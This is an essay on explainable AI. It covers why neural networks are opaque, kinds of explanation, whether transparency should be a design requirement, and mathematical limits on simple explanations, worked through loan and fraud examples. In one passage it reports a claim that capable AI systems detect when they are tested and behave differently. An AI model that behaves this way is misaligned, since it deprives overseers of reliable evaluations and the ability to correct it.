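# Explaining complex AI systems: why it is hard, and whether transparency should be a design requirement

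## What makes an AI decision opaque, and what an explanation is

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a scan, a longer sentence or a job interview. Many of these models reach their outputs by calculations that no person can follow. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain such outputs in a way that is both true of the model and understandable to the person receiving the explanation. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists work on the problem alongside computer scientists because it concerns what people need from an explanation as much as how the models work.

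It helps to begin with a decision that anyone can follow. Suppose a small lender scores its applicants with this table, and lends to anyone who reaches 6 points:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of at least $30,000 a year | 3 |
| At least two years in the current job | 2 |
| No missed payment in the past twelve months | 4 |

Ana earns $34,000, started her job eight months ago and missed a credit card payment five months ago. She gets 3 points for her income and nothing else, so the lender refuses her.

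She can redo this sum by hand and work out what would reverse the decision. Two years in the job would bring her to 5, which is still a refusal, but a clean payment record would bring her to 7. So if nothing else changes, she should wait a little over seven months, until the missed payment drops out of the twelve-month window, and apply again. If the card company recorded the missed payment by mistake, she knows which record to dispute. She can also reconstruct the lender's whole policy. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no, the ones that reach 6 points all have a clean payment record plus at least one of the other two conditions.

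Tables like this are in use. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) lists credit, healthcare and the prediction of reoffending among their applications. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, traces them back to criminal justice work in the 1920s. It reproduces one that screens for sleep apnea, which adds 4 points for being 60 or over and 4 for high blood pressure, and subtracts 6 for being female, among other items. A model whose actual steps a person can follow like this is usually called an interpretable model.

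### A network with every weight on paper

Now suppose the lender replaces the table with a neural network. Ana's details go in as a row of numbers: her income, her months in the job, her missed payments and perhaps a few hundred others. The network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive. If the total is negative, it passes on zero. With the inputs rescaled to similar sizes, one unit in the first layer might compute

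0.41 × income + 0.08 × months in job − 1.27 × missed payments − 0.33.

Each later layer does the same kind of sum on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a single number. If that number is above a cut-off, Ana gets the loan.

A training program, not a person, produced the 0.41. The engineers chose how many layers to have, which old loans to use as data and how to measure error. The program starts with random weights. It feeds in a small batch of old loans, compares the network's outputs with what those borrowers did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. By the end the network predicts repayment well, though nobody has written a rule about missed payments.

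The same goes for the far larger networks that produce text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets the customer tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Their developers set the conditions for growth, and when they look inside afterwards they find enormous grids of numbers.

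Suppose Ana's lender printed out every weight in its model. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million weights and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. At 500 numbers to a page, the weights would fill 100,000 pages. A person checking one operation per second without a break would need more than 300 years to check the calculations for a single picture.

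After all that, she would have confirmed the output but still have no idea why it came out that way, even though every number is visible. In the points table, "4 points for no missed payment" means something on its own, but the effect of the network's −1.27 on the loan depends on all the weights in the later layers and on everything else about Ana. It might matter a great deal for her and not at all for the next applicant.

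Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that size makes neural networks opaque. He takes models that most people agree are transparent, such as small decision trees (nested series of if-then questions), and adds properties of neural networks one at a time to see which make them opaque. A decision tree with a million nested conditions would be too large for a person to follow, just as a network is. He argues that units that switch on above a threshold don't make a model opaque, since simple tax systems work that way and people cope with them. He also rules out continuous numbers as the cause.

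Søgaard's argument is conceptual, and he did not test it on readers. But if he is right, no type of model is interpretable at every size. Even a points table, which is easy to follow when it has three lines, stops being easy to follow when it has three hundred thousand.

Søgaard also separates why a model gives a particular output for a particular input from how its training data produced its weights. Anyone can recompute a single number in even a gigantic decision tree from the data, so size alone doesn't make the second question hard to answer. It is harder for neural networks, because two identical copies trained on the same loans in a different order will end up influenced by different loans. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, between "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity", and suggests that progress on learning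 opacity would probably help with prediction opacity.

### Where opacity comes from, and when disclosure cures it

An AI system is opaque to a person when that person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Much of the literature on why this happens starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, summarise her three sources of opacity as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human-scale reasoning.

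Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque, and disclosure alone is enough to remove this kind of opacity. If Ana's lender had refused to show her the three-line table, it would have been as opaque to her as any network. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about decision trees, which vendors can and do keep proprietary. The standard example of opacity through secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes it as a fairly simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade secret law let them see it.

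Organisations often reply that people would game a system they could see. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this can happen but argue that four conditions must hold at once. The score must only loosely measure what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the characteristics disclosed. The change must be worth the effort or expense. And it must raise their score without making them any more deserving. The most valuable line in Ana's table does not meet the last condition, since someone who pays every bill for a year has presumably become a better risk.

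Disclosure alone is not enough when people lack the training to understand what is disclosed. If Ana is given the source code for a simple scoring program, she may not understand it, though a friend who writes software could explain it to her in five minutes. Along with the code, she needs some training or someone to explain it.

Disclosure cannot fix opacity that comes from complexity, because the 100,000-page printout already discloses everything. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that even someone with all the competence the task requires may face too many weights and connections to examine. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* concludes that regulation and education can ease the other problems, but that this one is inherent to machine learning. That seems too strong, because the problem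 is inherent to large learned models, while machine learning also produces small decision trees that are perfectly readable.

A lender can still disclose something useful. Cofone and Strandburg think commentators overstate the importance of technical inscrutability, because an organisation can always report what it built the system to predict, what data it used and how often the system errs for different groups. Ana could then learn whether the network wrongly refuses people like her more often than others, but not why it refused her.

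Rost adds a harder case, that of the most capable recent AI systems, which can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. An overseer who has the weights and training logs may therefore still not know what such a system will do in ordinary use. More broadly, he hypothesizes that opacity changes in kind as systems surpass their overseers, based on six cases that he rated alone.

### Kinds of explanation

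Besold and Uckelman think the lender explains nothing by telling Ana that the algorithm's output was "no". They compare this answer to a parent's "Because I said so", which gives a child a reason but no insight. On their account, an answer is an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

It follows that the right explanation depends on who is asking. Their example is the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson the answer is about wavelengths of light. At a dealership it may be that the dealer had no other colour in stock. For an AI system the people asking are usually one of these:

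- A developer, who wants to find out what has gone wrong inside the model so as to fix it.
- A professional user, such as a loan officer or a doctor, who has to judge when to override the output.
- The affected person, who wants to know whether the decision was a mistake and what would change it.
- A regulator, who cares less about Ana than about the pattern across all the applicants.

An explanation that serves one audience may be useless to another. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* criticises the habit of treating transparency as just releasing information, when the audience also has to receive and understand it.

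Explanations also differ in scope. "You scored 3, and the missed payment took off 4 points" explains one decision. "We lend to people with a clean record and either a decent income or a settled job" explains the whole model. With the points table, the explanation of the whole model also covers each decision, so Ana could have predicted her refusal before she applied. With a network, engineers may be able to say something about a single refusal without being able to explain the whole model, and the reasons that hold for Ana may not hold for her neighbour.

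The most important distinction for the rest of the subject is between a model that people can read directly and a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. LIME is a well-known method of this kind. Applied to Ana, it would generate many imaginary applicants who resemble her, some with a slightly higher income or a longer job history, and run each one through the network. It would then fit a short weighted sum that reproduces the network's outputs as closely as it can for applicants similar to her. The result might give −0.5 for the missed payment, +0.2 for income and −0.1 for months in job. Researchers call a list like this, with one number for each input's contribution, a feature attribution.

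To Ana, this would look a lot like the points table. But the lender used the table to reach its decision, whereas the weighted sum played no part in the network's refusal. The sum is a second, simpler model that stands in for the network. The faithfulness of such a model is how closely it matches what the network computes, and researchers have to measure it.

### Completeness against interpretability

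Gilpin and colleagues describe the central difficulty using two standards for judging an explanation. An explanation is *complete* to the extent that it describes the system accurately, which lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It is *interpretable* to the extent that a person can understand it, so it has to be simple and use words that mean something to that person. Completeness is close to faithfulness, but a faithful explanation can be incomplete. For example, "the missed payment cost you 4 points" is entirely faithful to the table but covers only a third of it.

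It is easy to make an explanation either complete or interpretable, but harder to make it both. A printout of a network's every weight and operation is complete, while "You have a poor credit history" is interpretable. The points table is both because there is so little of it to describe. For a deep network, making an explanation more complete tends to make it less interpretable, and vice versa. Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED, a program that converts a deep network into a decision tree. The trees match the network closely but can be so large that they are little easier to understand.

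Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects models to become harder to explain as they grow. A person can take in only so much information before an explanation stops helping. If a model becomes a thousand times bigger and its explanation has to stay the same length, the explanation must leave out more, and there are now mathematical proofs that simplification loses information. Losing detail doesn't always mean losing understanding, though. As Sarkar points out, physicists model much of the behaviour of fluids with equations that ignore the individual particles. But nobody can assume in advance that a given network has a similarly convenient higher-level description.

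Researchers disagree about how much an explanation can acceptably simplify. Besold and Uckelman are fairly relaxed, and cite the doctor who spares a patient the biochemistry. Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to offer a simplified description in order to increase trust if its users cannot understand its limitations. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a patient generally knows that the doctor has left things out and can ask for more. Ana has no warning that the three numbers she sees are a simplification.

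Gilpin and colleagues also cite a warning from another researcher, Herman, about using human ratings to evaluate explanations. People tend to prefer simpler explanations, a preference that psychologists have studied. A developer who tries to please these raters may therefore produce explanations that are persuasive but less faithful to how the system works. Gilpin and colleagues propose letting users ask for more detail when they want it, and judging an explanation method by how it performs across the whole range from the simplest explanations to the most complete.

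This raises three questions. Why is it so hard to explain a complex model both faithfully and briefly enough to follow? How much does people's preference for simple explanations affect which ones get made and which ones get believed? Should whoever commissions a system like the one Ana's lender uses require transparency before the system is built, or can engineers add it afterwards?

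## The ethical argument that transparency is a means to other goods

Most people who want transparency in AI want it for what it leads to. Philosophers call this instrumental value. If Ana can see how the lender reached its decision, she can dispute a mistaken record. If a regulator can see how the lender treats all its applicants, it can check whether women do worse than men.

Calling transparency instrumental can mean either that it is one way to achieve other goods or that those goods are impossible without it. If it is only one way, developers can use anything else that achieves the same goods, and the question is which method works best for the money and effort it takes. The claim that transparency is necessary is much stronger, and a single opaque system that is demonstrably fair, correctable and trustworthy would refute it.

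Writers often claim both that explanation is a means to some other good and that it is a necessary one. Joshua Brand, a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explanation an "instrumental means" to keeping meaningful human control over AI, and then a "necessary input" to it. He reasons that explanations let people justify their actions, that being able to justify an action lets them take responsibility for it, and that control consists of taking responsibility. This shows how explanation could help people keep control, but it doesn't yet show that nothing else could.

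### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from its various defenders, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system that makes or shapes important decisions about people is ethically acceptable only if people can secure certain goods: finding errors, fairness, contestability, accountability, warranted trust and the ability to plan.
2. Transparency helps people to secure these goods.
3. Nothing else secures them as well.
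4. Therefore, developers should build transparency in from the start.

In Ana's case, the goods look like this:

- **Finding errors.** Someone notices that the card company recorded a missed payment by mistake, or that the model misreads part-time income.
- **Fairness.** The lender treats applicants alike unless they differ in some way that matters to the loan.
- **Contestability.** Ana can challenge the refusal and get it reversed if it was wrong.
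- **Accountability.** Some identifiable person or firm has to answer for the refusal.
- **Warranted trust.** Ana and the loan officer rely on the system as far as it deserves, and no further.
- **The ability to plan.** Ana can work out what to do before she applies again.

The first premise is a moral claim that experiments can't settle, but the second and third are mostly empirical. Researchers can give explanations to one group of loan officers and not to another, then count how many wrong refusals each group catches. They can also compare explanations with alternatives such as audits and appeals. What counts as a wrong or unfair refusal is still partly a moral question, but once people agree on that, researchers can measure the rest.

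The third premise also isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Even if transparency is the best way to serve all six purposes, it follows that developers should build it in from the start only if adding it later works less well and if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, such as lower accuracy. People who make the argument often leave these two further empirical claims unstated.

Finally, the third premise could be true of some goods but not others. A method that detects discrimination well might not help someone plan her next application. Much of the disagreement below arises because writers have different goods in mind.

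### What transparency is supposed to contribute

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls gave one of the best-known versions of the second premise in 2019. They compared several sets of published AI principles and found that these largely restated the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. They argued that AI needs a fifth principle, explicability, which combines answers to "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" and enables the other four. People can't tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. They can't sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they know how the machine would make it. And when the result is unjust, they need to know whom to hold to account.

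These reasons require different kinds of information. A regulator needs the outcomes for thousands of applicants to find out whether a scoring system does harm, while an organisation chart and a contract might be enough to find out who is responsible. Neither task requires tracing Ana's application through the layers of the network.

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) builds this variation into its definition of transparency, which is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose. On this definition, transparency exists when the audience can get relevant, understandable information sufficient for the purpose. Transparency therefore differs from openness, which is an attitude. A leak can make a secretive organisation more transparent against its will, as Edward Snowden's disclosures did for the NSA, the American surveillance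 agency.

They give the example of a civil society group that asks a lender to show that its credit scoring is fair. The lender might supply information about its training data, its procedure for acting on scores, and a comparison of scores across groups.

Hayes and colleagues appear to make both the torch claim and the oxygen claim, but about different kinds of transparency. They write that nobody can uphold values without transparency about actual or likely harm. They also conclude that developers need not design a transparent algorithm if someone can demonstrate that it will do no harm where it is used, although they are wary of opaque algorithms in high-risk settings. These statements are consistent because the first is about a system's effects and the second is about its inner workings. Every good on the list requires some information about a system, but it is much less clear that every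 good requires information about the computation itself.

Paul Hayes, writing alone, takes a firmer position on dangerous uses. He too regards transparency as an instrumental value, good because it leads to knowledge, and he accepts that privacy or intellectual property can sometimes outweigh it. But he thinks that if a system poses a significant risk of harm, and no reasonable effort can make it transparent enough, the people responsible should neither build nor use it.

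Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, draws a similar distinction between effects and workings. "Outward" transparency covers such things as why a company built a system, how accurate it is, and whether the customer is talking to a machine. A company can provide it by being honest. "Functional" transparency concerns how the system computes its outputs, either in general or for one person. A prisoner could ask how COMPAS, the reoffending tool, weighs its 137 questions, or why it gave him a high risk score. When the argument is used to call for transparency by design, the dispute is usually about functional transparency, since outward transparency needs no technical breakthrough.

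In 2022, Kate Vredenburgh defended a moral right to explanation, whatever the law may grant, starting from people in Ana's position. People depend on institutions such as banks, employers and welfare offices, and they have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with those institutions. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so they can choose how to act. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied them so they can point out a mistake or hold someone responsible.

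This comes close to showing that explanation is indispensable for planning, because Ana can't plan around a rule she doesn't know. But the explanation has to be accurate. Suppose the lender tells her that she was refused because of the missed payment, when the network's output actually depended on her short time in the job. She waits seven months, applies again and is refused again. She would have been better off with no explanation, because then she might have tried a different lender.

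This literature pays less attention to professional users, a gap that Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, try to fill for medicine. They imagine a doctor who plans to give treatment X. A transparent model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With a different patient, she might find that the model had relied on a spurious association and keep to her own plan.

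Now suppose the model is opaque. If it has a better record than human doctors, a doctor who keeps to treatment X is knowingly choosing the option that is more likely to be wrong. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think she then loses some integrity, in the sense of loyalty to her own convictions. She might also invent a reason for the recommendation and pass it on to the patient.

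They add that doctors can learn from a transparent model even when they agree with it. A nurse may sense that a patient is going into cardiac arrest without being able to say why. If the model points to a particular breathing pattern, the nurse will know what to look for next time. Researchers can also learn this way. In one cited study, a model identified creatinine, a waste product in the blood, as a predictor of which cardiac arrest patients would do well on an artificial heart and lung machine. Researchers then developed a new score that included it.

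Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency gives hospitals a reason to prefer one model over another, and that other reasons can outweigh it. The benefit depends on the explanation closely matching the model and on staff having time to think, which they often lack in emergencies. Lim and colleagues cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

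### Pursuing the goods directly

Maya Krishnan objected in 2020 that if transparency is only a means to other goods, we could pursue those goods directly. People who ask for an interpretable model usually want to know whether it is reliable or whether it discriminates. They can test its reliability on cases with known answers, and they can check for discrimination by comparing how it treats different groups and by examining its training data.

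Some evidence supports her, including several examples that Walmsley describes. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants higher risk as white defendants. They found this by comparing scores with what happened later, without seeing the company's secret formula. Google Translate used to turn a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, which anyone could discover by typing in the sentences. Amazon scrapped an experimental hiring tool that had learned from years of mostly male CVs to mark down CVs containing words associated with women. The critics did not need a faithful account of the computation in any of these cases.

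These are all cases of bias across a group, though, and Walmsley points out that bias is harder to show in a single decision. Statistics can show a pattern, while an organisation can usually find some plausible defence of any one refusal. An audit may show that the lender refuses too many women, but Ana can't learn from it whether she should have been accepted or what she should do next. Direct testing therefore works very well for group fairness and overall error rates, and poorly for contestability and planning.

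Alex John London's objection, from 2019, is about cost. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because trials and long experience show that they help. London thinks medicine should treat AI the same way and insist on careful testing for a specific task. If a hospital chooses a readable model that is less accurate, some patients will get a worse diagnosis for the sake of an explanation that they may not have wanted. (Whether readable models really are less accurate is an empirical question in its own right.)

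Lim and colleagues agree that developers can in principle establish a model's accuracy and fairness without examining its internal workings. But they argue that knowing a model is right 95% of the time doesn't help a doctor tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient, whereas knowing the model's reasons might.

This reply succeeds only if explanations help doctors pick the right cases to overrule, since otherwise they don't improve on always following the model. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, so a doctor who always follows it makes 50 errors. If she reads its explanations and overrules it 60 times, correcting 40 mistakes and introducing 20, the total falls to 30 errors. If those numbers are reversed, it rises to 70. Showing that explanations help doctors choose well requires experiments with doctors, because philosophical argument can't establish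 it.

Other replies to London don't depend on how doctors perform. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (2026), argues that predictive reliability isn't enough for strong forms of explanation-based trust, which require access to the structures a model has learned. Buijsman, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), connects explainability to procedural justice, the fairness of the way someone reaches a decision.

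Procedural justice matters more for Ana than for a patient choosing a pill. A patient and her doctor both want the treatment that works, whereas Ana and her lender have partly opposed interests, and an "accurate" model here is one that predicts repayment well. She could accept that the model predicts repayment very well and still object if it counted her neighbours' debts against her. London's argument is strongest in medicine, where he made it.

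### Challenging a decision without understanding it

Calls for transparency often accompany calls for a right to challenge decisions. Walmsley argues that people can have this right without transparency, since someone can show that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how the machine produced it. He tentatively suggests that contestability could replace functional transparency where such transparency can't be achieved.

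Policy can make a system's decisions contestable by keeping a person in charge. A judge, for example, would treat a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence to weigh against the defendant's case and the judge's own view. Designers can also build contestability into the system, for instance by using successful challenges to train it further. Walmsley acknowledges that human review is slow, which may cancel out the advantage of using a machine, and that reviewers bring their own biases.

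How much this helps Ana depends on what is wrong. If the lender tells her which records it used, she can prove that she made the disputed card payment on time without understanding the network. But if all the records are correct and the model has given absurd weight to something, such as the month she applied, she can't say what the mistake was. She can still appeal and a human officer can look at her file, but if the officer doesn't know what the mistake was either, the officer will probably be tempted to accept the model's decision.

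A fresh review would avoid this and protect Ana, because the officer would decide her application without looking at the score. But it also means paying a person to make every contested decision from scratch, which is manageable if a few applicants appeal and defeats the purpose of the system if most do. So contestability without understanding works well for wrong inputs, and it also works for bad reasoning, but at a cost that depends on how many people appeal.

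### Justification in place of explanation

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu raise the most ambitious objection. They argued in 2026 that transparency is the wrong target and that everything people want from it comes from *justifiability*, a system's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct.

Muralidharan and Savulescu start by distinguishing reasons that explain an action from reasons that justify it. If a woman reports a colleague for stealing office supplies because she dislikes him, her dislike explains the report, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong. Explanations of AI outputs give the first kind of reason, and they think people mostly need the second.

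They describe a system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model writes an argument for why it is right. The argument need not reflect how the first model worked. In their example, Dave has late-stage cancer, and the model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because of his ethnic group. That explanation is faithful, but Dave can do little with it. Palliative care suits him because chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of food, and he comes from a community where eating together is a large part of what makes life worthwhile. His ethnicity was only a proxy for this. His doctor had the relevant facts but overlooked them, and the second model's argument, unlike the explanation, brings them to her attention.

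The example shows that a faithful explanation can fail to help. Lim and colleagues agree that justifications could sometimes help. Savulescu is an author on both sides of this exchange, and *Critical Engagement* contains some of the sharpest criticism of the idea. If a doctor hired a brilliant rhetorician to defend every decision she made, nobody would trust her more, because the rhetorician would defend the bad decisions just as fluently. The same problem applies to a language model that produces justifications on demand, and the danger grows as the model becomes more eloquent.

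Lim and colleagues also point out that tests have shown the first model's actual process to be accurate, but nobody has tested whether the reasoning in the justification would predict anything. And if the second model reasoned well enough for its arguments to be reliable, the hospital could use it to make the decisions instead.

Muralidharan and Savulescu answer the rhetorician by arguing that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert reader has a chance of spotting. They concede that people are imperfect at this.

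One of their own examples counts against that answer. Sam, who is Black, applies for a loan with a credit score of 680. The system refuses him, and the stated justification is that his score is below 720. A 720 threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but it typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score around 660. Sam's justification is true and its logic is sound, so an expert who reads it closely will find no error. The bias appears only when someone compares many decisions.

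Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this, and recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent with one another. They add that a faithful explanation of one case wouldn't reveal the bias either, since a fair model might also use race, or something correlated with it, to predict repayment. This is a good reason not to rely on single explanations. But here, as in Krishnan's proposal, the audit is what detects the bias, and it could compare the bank's decisions without any justifications.

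Their argument about planning has a similar weakness. They say that Sam doesn't need to know how the algorithm works, because a human banker makes the final decision. If Sam meets the reasonable standard given in the justification, the banker will see that there are no good grounds to refuse him. This assumes that bankers read the justifications critically and overrule the machine when they should. If they usually click "accept", Sam can meet the stated standard and still be refused, because the model never used that standard. The dispute therefore depends on how people behave when they use such systems, which needs to be tested by experiment.

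### Whether people meet the same standard

Several of these objections reflect a suspicion that critics ask more of machines than of people. John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2018. Nobody can inspect the neurons of a judge or a loan officer. People explain their decisions by saying what they believed and wanted, and others generally accept these explanations even though they may be incomplete or mistaken. Zerilli and colleagues think that if such explanations are good enough for people, the same kind should be good enough for algorithms.

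Hayes and colleagues agree with them, and Walmsley also suggests that full transparency may be an unrealistic standard. Muralidharan and Savulescu use the same comparison to support justifiability. People check whether a human official has been fair by asking whether the official's stated reasons were sensible and consistent, without trying to read the official's mind.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022, defending the double standard. They argue that in some situations, including in automated transport, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do.

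Lim and colleagues draw on another difference, from the philosopher Uwe Peters. People who give reasons tend to hold themselves to those reasons. If a loan officer tells Ana "I refuse anyone with a recent missed payment", the officer has made a commitment of sorts. Colleagues will notice if she approves the next such applicant, and she will probably feel some pressure to be consistent. Listeners have learned to expect this consistency. When a program generates plausible reasons after the fact, the same expectation is unwarranted, because the sentence it prints has no effect on how the model treats the next applicant.

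An eccentric loan officer affects only the applicants who happen to get her, and they can try another branch. If a bank uses a single model everywhere, the model's quirks affect every applicant. Engineers can also inspect and modify a model in ways that nobody could inspect or modify a judge, so it may be reasonable to ask for more transparency from models than from people.

Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against requiring a complete account of a network's computation before allowing its use, since no human decision-maker could meet that standard. But their argument doesn't justify explanations that are merely persuasive. A bank would object to an officer whose stated reasons had no connection to her decisions, and it should object to software that does the same.

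### If explanation is also valuable in itself

In all of these arguments, transparency is valuable only for its effects. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts the instrumental benefits but argues that explanations also have intrinsic value, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three arguments, from participation, from knowledge and from actualization, and considers them independent of one another.

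The three might apply to Ana in these ways. She should be able to take part in decisions about her own life, and she can't do that if she can't know the reasons for them. Knowing why things happen to her is valuable even if she can't change them. And people develop their abilities by reasoning and responding to reasons, but an unexplained "no" gives her no chance to do either.

A defender of the instrumental view could accept some of this. Hayes thinks that knowledge is good in itself and that transparency is valuable because it produces knowledge. He could accept nearly all of the second argument and still call transparency a means. The label makes little difference to the lender, because on either view Ana has a claim to know why it refused her, even if knowing won't get her the loan.

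If Colaner is right, though, experiments alone could not settle whether transparency should be a design requirement. Suppose trials showed that explanations don't help anyone catch errors, and that audits and appeals secure all six goods more cheaply. The instrumental argument for functional transparency would then fail, but Colaner's would still stand.

The explanation would also have to reach the person the decision affects. An inspector who examines the model in confidence may protect Ana from discrimination but does not help her understand the decision. The explanation would also have to be faithful, even if an invented one were helpful and did no harm, because an invented one would leave her with a false belief about why the lender refused her.

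Explanation can be valuable in itself without being an absolute requirement, because something more important can outweigh it. Few patients would want a hospital to miss tumours so that it could explain its scans. But anyone who wants to use an opaque model has to justify it. A lender, for example, would have to show before building the system that it would gain enough to make up for what applicants lost. If engineers could not explain the model faithfully to the people it refused, the lender could choose an interpretable model or leave the decision to an officer who could give her own reasons.

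## Mathematical limits on simple explanations of complex models

Much of the ethical argument depends on whether engineers can describe a complex model both briefly and accurately. Some researchers have tried to answer this question with mathematical proofs, and their results are easiest to follow on a model small enough to write out in full.

Suppose a bank's fraud model checks whether the customer's phone is abroad and whether the card is abroad each time the card is used. It flags the payment when exactly one of them is abroad. If the phone is at home and the card is abroad, a thief may have the card. If both are abroad, the customer is probably on holiday, so the model lets the payment through.

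The bank wants a simpler rule for its call-centre staff, and considers "flag if either is abroad" and "flag if the card is abroad".

| Phone | Card | Model | "Either is abroad" | "Card is abroad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Abroad | Home | Flag | Flag | Pass (wrong) |
| Home | Abroad | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Abroad | Abroad | Pass | Flag (wrong) | Flag (wrong) |

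The rule "flag if either is abroad" matches the model in three of the four cases, and "flag if the card is abroad" matches it in only two. But the four cases aren't equally common. If travellers with both phone and card abroad make 1% of all payments, "flag if either is abroad" matches the model on 99% of payments but is wrong on every payment those travellers make. Staff who relied on this rule would warn customers going on holiday to expect trouble with their cards, even though the model wouldn't flag their payments as long as they took their phones.

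### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function, g, that takes the same inputs as the model, f, and approximates its outputs. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g for every possible input. The first million digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a list of a million random digits has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

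Rao defines explanation error as the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve when approximating the model. The error can be worst-case, which is the largest disagreement on any possible input, or average, which weights the disagreement by how often each input occurs. "Flag if either is abroad" has an average error of 1%, but its worst-case error is total because it gives the traveller the opposite answer from the model.

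K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is lower than K(f) by more than a small constant, then g must differ from f on at least one input. To prove this, suppose g gives the same output as f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) can't be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g was simpler.

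This is sound but doesn't establish very much, because the explanation and the model might disagree on only one input that nobody ever submits. Rao also gives a minimum size for the worst-case error, which is the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. Any disagreement is total for a model that can only flag or pass, but for one that prints a risk score to six decimal places, the minimum is 0.000001, however much simpler the explanation is than the model.

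Rao makes the stronger claim that average error must also be above zero for any explanation simpler than the model. This is false when some inputs never occur. Suppose a version of the fraud model flags a payment if either the phone or the card is abroad. For amounts over $1 million, however, it instead looks up the answer in a table of a million random entries. The shortest program for this model is about a million bits long. If nobody makes a payment that large, the rule "flag if either is abroad" matches the model on every payment that occurs, so its average error is zero.

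Rao tries to rule this out by arguing that anyone could then describe the model more briefly, as the simple rule plus a list of corrections. Here, though, the corrections take up a million bits, so the description is no shorter. A real network may well behave strangely on inputs that nobody will ever give it, and an explanation can leave out that behavior without increasing its average error.

Rao also has a stronger result for random models. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million input combinations, and a coin toss could decide the output for each one. For nearly every model made this way, his argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% of the full table's length is wrong at least a quarter of the time. That limit is roughly 190,000 bits, or 4,000 words of ordinary text. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table, but that can't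 be right, because an explanation that listed 60% of the table and answered "pass" for every other input would be wrong only about 20% of the time.

So some models have no short explanation that approximates them, even on average. But a bank would have no use for a random model. A model that predicts fraud well on new payments must have captured some regularities in the data, and regularities make a shorter description possible.

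Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people find easy to understand. In Python, "exactly one is abroad" can be written `p^c` and "at least one is abroad" `p|c`, so the two rules are the same length. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation would also be short, but no computer could finish running it, and nobody would learn from reading it why a particular move is good.

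### Explaining one region at a time

An explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover part of what the model does. For customers whose phone is at home, a rule that mentions only the card, "flag if the card is abroad", describes the fraud model exactly. For customers whose phone is abroad, the rule "flag if the card is at home" is also exact.

Local explanations also contradict each other. A customer who learns at home that the bank flags foreign payments, and then takes her phone on holiday abroad, will expect her payments there to be flagged, but they won't be. A local explanation therefore needs a statement of where it stops applying, because the recipient can't work that out from the explanation itself.

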